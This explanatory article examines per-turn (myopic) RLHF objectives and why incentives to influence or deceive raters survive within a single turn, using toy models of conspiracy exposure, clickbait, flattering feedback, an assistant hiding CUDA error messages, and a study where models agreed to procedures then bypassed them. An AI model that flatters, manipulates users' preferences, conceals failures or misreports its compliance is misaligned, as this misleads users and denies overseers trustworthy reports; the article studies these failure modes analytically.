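# Influence on human judgment that pays off within a single turn

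## What is a per-turn objective, and which incentive does it remove?

A per-turn objective, also called a myopic objective, is a training goal for an AI system that counts only the reward for the current reply and gives later replies no weight. This matters for chatbots because much of their training uses people's ratings to make highly rated kinds of reply more frequent, and replies can change the people who rate them. A reply may teach, flatter or mislead someone, and many conversations may alter what they like. A system whose reward depended on months of ratings could therefore gain by making people easier to please. A per-turn objective removes that incentive. Whether the system can still gain by swaying the person about to rate its current reply is a separate question.

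### How ratings train a language model

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text, after which it can answer any message in many ways, good and bad. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make the good answers more likely. Reinforcement learning methods adjust a system's behaviour by trial and reward.

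In the usual form of RLHF, the model writes two replies to the same message and a rater picks the better one. The rater may be a paid annotator who judges replies to other people's messages, or a user who scores the answer to their own question. Training needs far more scores than people can supply, so developers train a reward model, a second network that takes a message and a reply and predicts the human verdict as a number. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an update to the language model's parameters makes the high-scoring replies more probable. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), a theoretical paper on learning from comparisons, describes a loop in which the updated model writes new pairs of replies, people compare them, and developers use the enlarged set of comparisons to train a new reward model and then the language model again.

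The reward model learns only from the raters' verdicts. If raters tend to prefer a certain tone as well as accuracy, both raise the score.

### Turns, horizons and ordinary RLHF

A turn is one message to the system and the system's reply. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of longer interactions with language models, treats a conversation as a chain of turns in which each reply changes the situation the next one has to address, including the user's goals, the progress of the task, and the course of the discussion. On that view, the quality of a turn depends partly on its effect on later turns, which a per-turn objective leaves out.

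The optimization horizon is the number of steps whose rewards count in training. If r₁ is the reward at the current step, r₂ the reward at the next, and so on, training with horizon H maximizes the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H. Many methods use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and maximize the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … instead. The objective is per-turn when each step is one turn and the sum contains only r₁, because H is 1 or γ is 0.

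A per-turn objective limits which rewards count, but not what the model can read. The model may still have a long conversation in its context when it answers, and it can tailor its answer to everything the user has revealed so far, even unintentionally.

Ordinary RLHF on single replies comes close to this definition. The messages normally come from a fixed dataset, so a reply has no effect on which message comes next. In an Atari game, a standard testing ground for reinforcement learning, each move changes the screen and therefore what the player can win later. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, as a result, the whole reply in RLHF receives one reward, and the optimization problem needs no time horizon or discount factor. Such a problem is called a contextual bandit, in which a system sees a context, takes one action, receives one reward and starts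 again. According to *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025), every reinforcement learning problem becomes a contextual bandit if actions have no effect on the next state, and researchers were training interactive translation systems this way before large language models existed.

For this reason, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) classes standard RLHF as similar to a myopic objective, on the condition that a step means a conversation turn. If a step means a token instead, a reply runs to hundreds of steps, and training does reward an early sentence for setting up a later one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes both ways of modelling the problem, as a sequence of tokens with a reward at the end or as one large action. The training is the same under either description, so a "myopic" chatbot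 is short-sighted only between replies and can build up a case over several paragraphs within one.

Some current training has a horizon longer than one turn. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) trains language models in social conversation by having them talk to copies of themselves. The reward depends on the outcome of the finished conversation and is passed back to every earlier turn, so a remark in the opening turn can earn credit for an effect that appears at the end. The argument for per-turn objectives does not apply to a model trained this way.

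### The incentive that a short horizon removes

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a small example. A system deals with one user, Bob, and at each step it either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Bob can be in one of two cognitive states. A cognitive state, written θ, includes everything in a person that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and mood. In his natural state, Bob hates conspiracy content and scores it at −100, and he scores inaction at 10. (The 10 comes from the paper's AI personal trainer example, which has the same mathematical structure.) One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and in that influenced state he scores conspiracy content at +100 and inaction at −100. If the system does nothing, he drifts back to his natural state.

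Bob scores each step from the state he is in when the step begins. The system therefore loses 100 points for the first exposure, because Bob is still in his natural state when he judges it, and gains 100 for every later one. The totals below assume Bob starts in his natural state.

| Horizon | Influence at every step | Do nothing at every step | Better for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 | Do nothing |
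| 2 steps | −100 + 100 = 0 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Do nothing |
| 3 steps | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Influence |

Over H steps, constant influence earns 100H − 200 and constant inaction earns 10H, so influence earns more from the third step on, and the gap grows by 90 with each further step. Over shorter horizons, inaction also beats plans that mix the two. For example, converting Bob and then stopping yields −200 over two steps, because the converted Bob resents inaction.

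Bob's ratings and the system's powers are the same in every row of the table. Only the number of counted steps differs, and it determines whether turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is the best available policy. Horizons of one and two give the better result without a rule against conspiracy theories or a definition of manipulation.

The effect does not depend on these particular numbers. The paper proves a theorem for a class of simple settings with two cognitive states, a finite number of situations, no randomness and no way back once the person has changed. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then at some sufficiently long horizon every optimal policy includes the influence. The price of bringing the change about drops out, because a one-off cost, however large, shrinks to nothing when the average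 runs over enough steps. (Bob can revert, so he falls outside the theorem, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

Short horizons also rule out some influence. If wearing down someone's resistance to an idea takes ten turns, a system trained on three-turn episodes can never finish, so training never rewards it for doing so.

A short horizon also discourages some good influence. Teaching someone a difficult concept, for example, can take many turns and annoy them at the start. In the personal-trainer example, Diana is tired, lies on the couch and resents being nudged to exercise, but once she is up and energized, she wants the nudges. Many readers will think that nudging Diana is fine and converting Bob is not. But the rewards are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the cases apart, and a per-turn objective discourages both.

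One could object that if the ratings are right, Bob is better off as a contented conspiracy theorist, and the longer horizon finds the better outcome. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes that the ratings of two different Bobs share a common scale, so that the later Bob's enthusiasm can make up for the earlier Bob's disgust. Philosophers and economists dispute that assumption. In practice the ratings are also error-prone estimates, so a sum across two states of mind is even harder to trust. Still, the objection shows that arguing for short horizons requires a view about which influence is unwelcome.

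The example also shows an incentive that a short horizon leaves in place. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, then with a horizon of one, showing him more conspiracy content yields a reward of 100 and withholding it yields −100, so the per-turn system feeds his belief. It has no incentive to convert anyone, but it does have a strong incentive to please people who were already converted. Some influence on the person also increases the reward within the same turn, as the paper shows with a model of clickbait.

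### Keeping the incentive hidden from the learner

The proposal to use short horizons against this kind of influence is older than the Bob example. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) starts from recommender systems, which pick the articles or videos that a user sees. If designers score such a system by how well it predicts clicks, it can improve by getting better at prediction or by changing its audience into people whose clicks are easier to predict. The designers want only the first, but both raise the score. Human ratings have the same weakness, since a system can raise them by altering what people want.

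Krueger and colleagues suggest managing a system's incentives, because they consider it intractable outside the laboratory to list and penalize every unwelcome strategy. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would raise performance. The incentive is revealed if the learning algorithm, given unlimited capacity and experience, would pick the behaviour up more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. A system may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for example because the strategy is too hard to learn. The incentive to convert Bob is present whatever the designers do, but a per-turn objective hides it.

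Hiding an incentive removes a whole class of strategies without anyone having to foresee them. It also works better in one respect than an outright ban on changing people's preferences, because a system with an incentive to keep preferences fixed might withhold good arguments that would change minds. A system with no incentive either way can present those arguments, though it may still cause harmful changes by accident.

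Setting γ to zero turned out not to be enough to hide an incentive from a learner. Krueger and colleagues built two small "unit tests" in which a learner can sacrifice present performance for future gain, and a myopic learner should decline. One is a prediction task with two targets, both zero on average. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them is a mistake now, but it makes the other target less variable at the next step and so reduces later errors. The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step and one that always defects averages −½, so cooperation is the better long-term policy. But defection always gives the higher reward on the current step, so a learner passes the test by defecting.

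Plain myopic learners passed both tests almost every time. Failures were frequent when the researchers added population-based training with large populations. This method runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic, but the selection process favored learners that happened to invest in the future, because they looked better by the time they were compared.

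Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth, also failed, even without selection. With γ set to zero, its agents cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. This happened because an agent that mostly repeats itself tends to cooperate just after it has cooperated, when its reward is higher because of the previous step. The higher reward then raises the estimated value of cooperating now, even though the previous act of cooperation produced it.

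To remedy this, the researchers tried context swapping, which moves learners between parallel copies of the environment so that none of them benefits from the later effects of its own actions. In the unit tests, this reduced failures to near the baseline, although cooperation still reached 20 percent in some cases with ten learners and the most frequent selection. It did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where showing an article increases a user's interest in similar ones. In that simulation, population-based training produced more accurate recommenders, but also faster and larger drift in users' interests.

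These are toy environments, and the drift in the news simulation was built in, but they show that the horizon in the update rule can differ from the horizon of the whole process. Similarly, a company that trains a chatbot per turn but then keeps whichever version retains users longest has added a selection step with a horizon of weeks. A coincidence like the one in Q-learning could also arise when users rate answers to their own questions. A user who has grown fond of a chatbot through months of flattery may rate today's flattering reply generously, and training would credit today's reply for that rating.

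### When a system is truly myopic

Carroll and colleagues add a case in which the long horizon comes from what the system measures. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video separately, taking the one with the highest predicted value. Although this looks like a horizon of one, the predicted value was the watch time of the user's whole session, which depends on later videos that the same system also selects.

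The company then deploys the recommender, records how long sessions last, retrains the predictor on those records and deploys the recommender again. Each round estimates the long-term value of a choice given how the system currently chooses, then shifts the system towards the choices with the highest estimates. In reinforcement learning this alternation is called policy iteration, and if the estimates are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that maximizes the long-term measure. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a recommender is the longest one found in the metrics it optimizes. They concede that the proof simplifies real systems, in which estimates are noisy, audiences change, and platforms filter and re-rank what the predictor proposes. How much these complications weaken the effect is an open question.

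Whether a chatbot's objective is per-turn depends on what the rating measures, not on the training algorithm. A rater's verdict on one reply covers one turn. If the developer instead scores each reply by whether the user came back the next day, the training code may look the same, with one reward per reply, but the reward now depends on the user's later behavior, which restores the incentive to cultivate the user.

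Suppose a developer ensures that the score reflects one reply and nothing later, that no selection step favours versions that pay off over weeks, and that retraining does not let past influence affect present ratings. Bob is then safe from a system that would use one turn to convert him so that it could benefit later. But a person still has to read the reply before rating it, and the reply can influence that person. What incentive to influence the rater remains when only the current rating counts?

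## Why does an incentive to influence the rater survive when only one turn counts?

A per-turn objective removes the incentive to change a person now for better ratings later, but it leaves the incentive to change them just before they give the current rating. The rater reads the reply before scoring it, and reading it changes their cognitive state, for example by teaching them something, flattering or annoying them, or making them surer of a view. They then score the reply in that changed state. If some replies score well because of their effect on the rater, training makes those replies more frequent, even though no later reward counts.

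Training favours whatever raised the score, so the incentive to influence the rater exists even if the system does not plan or represent the fact that someone will rate it. Carroll and colleagues describe a chatbot trained this way that reasons over only one step but still implicitly infers parts of the user's state and fits its reply to them.

A system with no stake in later reward can still gain by deceiving the rater, because hiding a mistake from the person about to grade a reply earns reward immediately and gives up none. The online essay *Open Problems with Myopia* sets out, before qualifying it, the common intuition that such a system should not deceive, since a deceiver gives up reward now for reward later. That reasoning fits a system that behaves well in training so that it can act differently afterwards, but not one that hides a mistake to get a better grade on its current reply.

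### A reward function that depends on the rater's state

Reinforcement learning usually treats a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S that the world can be in, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step. R is fixed, so the same step always earns the same reward, even if the person whose wishes R is supposed to capture has changed.

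Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds a set Θ of cognitive states and gives every θ in it a reward function of its own:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

The transition function now covers the person as well as the world. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in situation s with the person in state θ, leads to situation s′ and state θ′. For a chatbot, s is the conversation so far, a is a reply and θ is the rater's state. The same reply can then have two scores, one from the rater in state θ and one from the rater in state θ′, and the mathematics doesn't determine which score training should maximize. The designer has to choose, and the paper treats this as a value judgement about which version of the person the system should serve.

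The paper proves that any DR-MDP can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP once someone has decided whose score to use for a step that takes a person from θ to θ′. Treating the person as part of the world and including θ in s doesn't remove the need for that decision. The extra notation is useful because it makes the decision explicit.

To say that a system influenced someone, one has to say what would have happened otherwise. The paper's baseline is an inaction policy, π_noop, which does nothing at every step. People change without any help from AI, so the baseline is a probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states that the person might pass through under inaction. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

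P(θ-sequence | π) ≠ P(θ-sequence | π_noop)

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. If even one optimal policy leaves the person's natural course alone, there is no incentive in this sense. (As printed, the sequence stops at θ with index H − 1, which at horizon one is only the state before the reply. The paper's claims about horizon one make sense only if the sequence also includes the state after it.)

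This definition is deliberately wide. It includes side effects, so if an objective rewarded a system only for acting randomly, and the random actions happened to change people, the objective would count as creating an incentive for influence. The definition also applies whether the influence is good or bad. A tutor who explains fractions influences a pupil by changing the pupil's beliefs.

For chatbots, the baseline of inaction is hard to define. It could be an empty reply or no chatbot at all, and almost any informative answer influences its reader compared with either. It is therefore almost trivial that an incentive to influence the reader exists in conversation. It is harder to determine whether the score a reply gains through its influence corresponds to anything the person would want.

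### Scoring before or after the change

Two of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare are relevant to a single turn. The myopic objective maximizes the expected value of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the score from the person's state when the step begins. The final-reward objective adds up the scores of all steps, each taken from the person's state at the end. For a single turn, the two formulas differ only in a subscript. The myopic objective maximizes R_θ₀(a) and the final-reward objective maximizes R_θ₁(a), where a is the reply and θ₀ and θ₁ are the rater's states before and after reading it.

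The subscript changes the optimal action for Bob, whom one exposure turns into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob scores from his earlier state, converting him is optimal only at horizons of three or more. If he scores from his later state, the first exposure gives a reward of 100 instead of −100, while doing nothing leaves him unchanged and still gives 10. Converting Bob is then optimal even at horizon one, because the Bob who objected to the exposure never scores it. Carroll and colleagues therefore call final reward a "carte blanche" for influence.

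A small rearrangement shows where the incentive sits:

R_θ₁(a) = R_θ₀(a) + [R_θ₁(a) − R_θ₀(a)]

The term before the bracket is the reply's value to the person as they were before reading it, and the bracket is how much reading it added to that value. For Bob, the exposure scores −100 + 200 and inaction scores 10 + 0. Training on scores given after reading maximizes the sum of both terms. Shortening the horizon does not change the bracket, because the bracket contains no future reward.

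It is not entirely clear which formula fits real ratings, and the paper lists standard RLHF under both objectives. If each step is a conversation turn, the reply may be scored by the annotator's preferences before reading it (θ₀) or after (θ₁), "depending how one models the feedback". If each step is a token, RLHF resembles final reward, because annotators judge the finished text from the state they are in after reading it. This reading assumes that annotators return to a common starting state before each new reply. Carroll and colleagues concede that it also stretches the idea of preference change, since every added token becomes a chance to alter what the annotator likes. Still, annotators can't rate a reply before reading it, so θ₁ describes what happens more literally.

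A reply that puts the annotator in a generous mood can make a thumbs-up more likely when it is rated alone, but it may gain nothing in a comparison. An annotator who picks the better of two replies normally reads both first, so the same mood affects how they judge each one. Influence helps a reply win a comparison only if it favours that reply over the other, for example by convincing the annotator that this answer is right and the other wrong.

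Whom the system has an incentive to influence also depends on who the rater is. When a paid annotator scores a conversation between a chatbot and somebody else, the direct incentive is to influence the annotator, and the state of the person in the conversation may never be measured. A tone that wins over annotators may also work on users, but Carroll and colleagues leave that link for later research. When users rate answers to their own questions, the system advises the same person it gains by influencing.

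A reasonable argument for scoring afterwards is that people often judge better in retrospect. Someone who has just followed a clear explanation of compound interest can assess it in a way they couldn't have ten minutes earlier. In that case, the change in their judgment includes real learning. Even if a designer could subtract that change from the score, doing so would discard the learning along with the manipulation.

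### Clickbait

Scoring from the earlier state would protect Bob, but it fails in other cases. Carroll and colleagues show this with a recommender that offers a user either news or clickbait. The user starts out trusting and scores clickbait above news. After consuming clickbait, they become disillusioned with the recommendations. From then on, they score news above clickbait and are less satisfied overall.

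The argument depends on the order of the scores and the size of the later loss, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a trusting user gives clickbait 3 and news 2, while a disillusioned user gives news 0 and clickbait −2. With a horizon of one step, clickbait wins by 3 to 2. With a horizon of two, clickbait followed by news totals 3, news twice totals 4, and news followed by clickbait does best with 5. The paper's table of optimal policies shows the same pattern. Under real-time reward, where each step is scored from the person's state at that step, the system serves news until the last step and then switches to clickbait, because the damage can no longer lower a later score. A system that keeps running and always plans at least two steps ahead never reaches a last step, so it keeps serving news. One that plans only a single step ahead serves clickbait whenever it meets a trusting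 user.

*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) formalizes a related trade-off. In its model, dissatisfied users may leave the service, and the content with the highest immediate reward is not necessarily the most likely to keep them.

Putting the two examples side by side at horizon one gives an awkward result.

| Choice at horizon one | Scored from the state before | Scored from the state after |
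|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state: conspiracy content or nothing | −100 against 10, so nothing | 100 against 10, so conspiracy content |
| Trusting user: clickbait or news | 3 against 2, so clickbait | −2 against 2, so news |

Each way of scoring prevents the failure that the other allows. Clickbait does badly when users score it afterwards because they are disappointed before they give the score. Likewise, a rater who sees through a chatbot's inflated opening by the last paragraph will mark the reply down. But if the advice fails a week later, the rating won't reflect that because it has already been given.

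The examples also differ in how the reward comes about. The system gets 100 points from Bob only because he changed. It gets 3 points for the clickbait because of a taste the user already had, and the user's later disillusionment doesn't affect the score. Both count as influence under the wide definition, but a narrower notion from Everitt and colleagues (2021), the instrumental control incentive, separates them. Roughly, a system has this incentive if it could earn a different amount by setting the person's later state directly. That is true when Bob scores afterwards. It isn't true when the clickbait is scored from the user's earlier state, so the harm to the user is a side effect of the system's choice rather than the means to its reward.

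### What a change of horizon does

Carroll and colleagues use these cases to explain why researchers had disagreed about horizons. Changing the length of the horizon can change whether a given kind of influence can be completed, whether it is worthwhile, and whether the reward includes its later harm.

One of the paper's appendix examples covers all three. At the start, a system commits either to leaving a person alone, which earns 1 per step, or to influencing them, which takes two steps and earns −10 on each. From the third step, the changed person gives a reward of 9, which falls by one each step and eventually goes below zero.

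| Horizon | Total from influence | Total from leaving alone | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 | The system cannot complete the influence |
| 2 | −20 | 2 | Possible, but too costly |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Still just too costly |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence is optimal |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence is still optimal |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | The later harm now outweighs the gain |

Influence is optimal only at horizons 6 through 15. A researcher who compared horizons of 5 and 10 would therefore conclude that long horizons cause manipulation, while one who compared 10 and 20 would conclude that they prevent it. The paper also constructs a contrived case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one, though its authors expect real cases to switch between optimal and suboptimal only a few times.

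The earlier papers each covered a different stretch of such a progression. Krueger and colleagues recommended myopia, and so did *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on manipulation that a system's designers never intended. This advice is effective against influence that takes time to carry out or to be rewarded. Minmin Chen's 2019 talk on YouTube's recommender favoured longer horizons instead. One of the company's reasons was that the harm from clickbait shows up late.

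Everitt and colleagues and, in 2022, Farquhar and colleagues gave examples in which influence is rewarded within a single step. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a system decides once which posts to show a user. The posts shift the user's opinions, which help determine how much the user clicks. The system's single reward therefore depends partly on how it changed the user. A reply that sways its rater has the same structure. These examples do not contradict the case for myopia, which concerns influence whose reward arrives after the step that caused it.

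Shortening the horizon cannot remove influence that is already optimal at horizon one, because a horizon of zero would count no reward and give the system no reason to prefer one action to another. Lengthening the horizon can help, but only if the harm eventually lowers the person's ratings, and it may also encourage other kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues sketch a recommender for which a longer horizon removes the incentive for clickbait but could also let the system learn to form addictive habits in users. Whether real recommenders trained over long horizons had learned such strategies was an open empirical question when they wrote.

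### A critique, some praise and an easier user

The same trade-offs appear in a conversation with three possible replies. Suppose a user shares a draft grant application and asks a chatbot for feedback. The user would rate a careful critique 6 and warm praise 8, and neither would affect later ratings. The third possible reply is advice to stop caring what reviewers think and treat the application as self-expression. The user would find this odd and rate it 4, but it would lower their standards and raise each of their next ten ratings by 1 point. On reflection, once they knew the funder's decision, the user would value the critique most.

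| Horizon | Critique | Praise | Reply that lowers standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 11 | 6 | 8 | 4 + 10 = 14 |

Praise wins at horizons one to four and ties with the third reply at five. From six onwards, the third reply wins. This fits the prediction in the essay *on preference manipulation in reward learning processes* that if AI systems exploit shifts in human preferences, it is probably because the shifts give them reward functions that are easier to satisfy.

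In this example, a per-turn objective stops training from favouring a reply whose only merit is that it makes the user undemanding. But praise still outscores the critique, whether the objective counts only the current turn or later turns as well.

The outcome would be different if misleading praise lowered later ratings. Suppose the user gradually discovers the draft's faults and takes a point off each of the ten later ratings. Praise then totals 8 − 10 = −2 over eleven turns, and if only praise and critique were available, any horizon of four or more turns would favour the critique. But with the third reply also available, a horizon long enough to penalise praise also rewards lowering the user's standards. Over eleven turns, that reply totals 14, the highest of the three.

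### Taste, belief and preference

The praise leads the critique by two points, and those points can come from different places.

A high rating for praise may come from a taste the user already had. Some people like hearing that their work is good, whether or not it is. Such a user would also have given the praise an 8 from their earlier state, so the bracket in the formula is zero. The system has exploited the user's taste without changing it, which the formal definition does not count as influence. Asking the user to score from their earlier state would not help, since they had the same taste then. Cases where the user's state doesn't change at all must be rare, because praise usually lifts a person's mood, and mood is part of θ.

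Praise may also earn points by changing what the user believes. If a user does not care for compliments and wants an accurate verdict on the draft, praise can still convince them that the draft is strong. They then judge the praise to be accurate and reward it for that. Their preferences have not changed, but this counts as influence because θ includes beliefs.

Carroll and colleagues find it strange to say that someone's reward function has changed when the person has only revised a belief about the world, but they point out that current methods of learning from ratings cannot distinguish the two. If a better method could, a designer might move beliefs out of θ and into s, the description of the situation. The same misleading praise would then no longer count as influence on the reward. But the system could still gain by making the user's beliefs worse unless the designer chose an objective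 that prevented this, such as one that scores each reply as the user would under correct beliefs.

The praise may also change what the user prefers, which is influence on any reading of the definition. For example, it might persuade the user that encouragement matters more than accuracy at this stage of a project. The user could then give the praise an 8 while knowing that the draft has faults.

We can tell these cases apart by imagining either that the user learns the truth about the draft just before rating, or that they give the rating from their earlier state.

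| Source of the extra points | Rating if the user knows the draft is weak | Rating from the earlier state | Influence under the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing taste for praise | Stays high | High | No |
| Changed belief about the draft | Falls | Lower | Yes, as long as θ includes beliefs |
| Changed preference for encouragement | Stays high | Lower | Yes |

It can be hard to tell whether a real reply has changed a person's preferences or only their beliefs. In an example from the essay on preference manipulation, a person and an AI prepare dinner together, and the AI remarks on how healthy or popular the various dishes are. Such remarks may well change what the person wants to eat. A remark about health could do so only by changing what the person believes about the dish, without changing their underlying wish to eat well. Whether this counts as a new preference depends on how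 finely one describes what people want.

A reply that influences the user is not necessarily objectionable either. Part of the critique's rating of 6 may come from the same mechanism. A user who thought the budget section was fine reads a convincing account of why it is not, changes their mind and rates the reply higher for it. Because a reply can change the user's mind before they rate it, the rating rewards both true explanations and false reassurance, provided the user believes them.

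Changing the rater's beliefs is also the way to gain extra points that depends least on the rater's character. A rater who is unmoved by flattery, has stable preferences and wants only to reward accuracy will still give a false reply the higher score if it convinces them that it is true.

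## Can a careful, unbiased rater still be moved by one reply?

Three models, one from AI research and two from economics, explain how a system can get undeserved ratings even from an unbiased rater who understands probability well. The models rest on different assumptions about what the rater knows, so they suit different kinds of rating.

### Rating work from a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses assistants that do part of their work out of the user's sight. For example, a user may give ChatGPT's answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without opening the web pages it read. The rater in the paper's model has fixed preferences and no moods for the assistant to exploit, but sees only some of what happened and has to form a belief about the rest.

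Let s be everything that happens during a job, G(s) the job's true value to the rater, and O(s) the part that the rater sees. After seeing that part, the rater considers various courses of events s′ possible and gives each a probability B(s′ | O(s)). The job's apparent value is the average over these possibilities:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

The rater compares pairs of jobs and tends to choose the one that appears more valuable, more reliably when the gap is bigger. Researchers call this pattern Boltzmann rationality. Lang and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF, given unlimited comparisons, learns G_obs up to a constant if the same events always look the same to the rater. Training then favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs, although the rater would want the one with the highest average G, written J.

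A job's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or again zero. The paper uses these errors to define two ways for a policy to go wrong, both relative to the truly best policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and also a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because raters overrate it more.
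- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower J. It gives raters a fairer picture of its work at a cost that isn't worth paying.

The paper illustrates overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. If the student spends the whole hour explaining it, the adviser is better informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

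The paper's central result, Theorem 4.5, is that if the truly best policy is not among those that look best to the rater, and RLHF settles on one that looks best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because, for any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals J_obs − J. The policy that RLHF picks has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so this difference is larger for it. The chosen policy must therefore produce more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

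### Hiding an error message

In the paper's main example, a user asks an assistant to install two pieces of software. The whole job can take place within one turn, and rewards after that turn don't count. The assistant first installs drivers for a graphics card, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5.

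The assistant can run the CUDA installation normally, so that the log shows either a success or an error. Or it can add a short piece of code that discards error messages, so that the log still shows a success but not a failure. The user values a hidden failure r points lower than a visible one.

The rater sees only the log. If the log ends after the drivers are installed, either the assistant stopped there or the CUDA installation failed and the assistant hid the error. Let p_H be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure. The table shows average values if CUDA installs successfully half the time, r = 1 and p_H = 1/2.

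| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True value (J) | Apparent value (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The policy that logs errors is actually the best one, but RLHF selects the policy that hides them. The rater overestimates the hiding policy by 1.5 points on average and judges the logging policy accurately, which makes this a case of deceptive inflation.

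The assistant loses 5 points for a visible failure and p_H × (5 + r) points for a silent log, where p_H is the rater's probability that the log hides a failure and r is the extra penalty for concealment. Hiding therefore scores higher whenever p_H is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 1, the rater has to be more than 83 percent sure of a hidden failure before honesty scores higher. If the user doesn't mind concealment as such, so that r is 0, hiding scores higher unless the rater is certain. If the rater is only 20 percent suspicious, honesty scores higher only when r exceeds 20 points, four times the penalty for the failure itself.

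Making the rater more suspicious does not always help. Suppose that CUDA succeeds only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, for a true value of 1. A rater who is 90 percent sure that silence hides a failure gives stopping an apparent value of −4.4. Trying CUDA with full logging has a true and apparent value of −2.5, so RLHF picks it. This is called overjustification, because the assistant makes an attempt that will probably fail in order to avoid a silence that would look worse to the rater than a visible failure.

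Lang and colleagues checked the switching point in small simulations with an artificial rater, and it matched the formula exactly. They also construct a case that no way of rating can fix. The best option usually leads to an excellent result but occasionally to one that looks different. A second option always leads to a mediocre result that looks the same to the rater as the excellent one. If the rater scores that shared appearance highly, training picks the second option, which always produces it. If the rater scores it poorly, training avoids both options. Better judgement would not help, because the rater never receives the information needed to tell the two results apart.

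### A rater who knows the system's habits

Lang and colleagues also report an exception. If the rater knows the assistant's exact policy and how its environment works, and uses Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on new evidence, then J_obs equals J for every policy. The rater may still misjudge single jobs, but the errors cancel out on average. Such a rater could even give correct average ratings without looking at the work, by calculating what the policy achieves.

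The installation example shows why. If an assistant always tries CUDA and always hides errors, silence after the drivers can only mean failure. A rater who knows this sets p_H to 1. The hiding policy's apparent and true values are then both 3, so it loses to the honest policy, which has a value of 3.5.

The paper calls these conditions unrealistic. A rater whose p_H is one half need not be careless, since that may be a fair estimate of what assistants in general do. The estimate becomes wrong when training changes this assistant's policy so that silence is a stronger sign of a problem than before. To keep up, the rater would have to relearn the assistant's habits after each update. The reward model adds a further delay, because it keeps scoring new replies based on how much raters trusted the assistant when they gave their verdicts.

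### How much raters miss in practice

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, add lack of competence to lack of access as a reason why a rater may have a partial view. Someone may read every line of an attempted proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. This makes the model relevant to ordinary chat, where the whole reply is on the screen but the facts that would confirm it are not. Lang and Forré also mention an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the camera angle made the hand seem to be holding it. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people who had little time to check.

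Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, measured how much people can miss when they see only a model's text. Shin told six models from 2024 and 2025 to follow a set procedure, such as opening each file individually, and compared what they wrote with logs of what they did. With the default instructions, none of them followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it and then bypassed it all ten times. Nine people who saw only the models' text then tried to judge in which sessions the models had complied. They recognized none of the fifteen compliant sessions, and they agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance.

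Shin concludes that no reader, human or AI, can detect the gap from text alone, but the theorem behind this claim, the data processing inequality, doesn't prove it. The theorem guarantees only that analysing a text cannot extract more information about the work than the text contains, and a reply may contain a lot or a little. The study also doesn't compare models before and after training on ratings, so it doesn't show that ratings caused the behaviour. It does suggest that a rater who reads only the final message may score honest work no higher than a shortcut.

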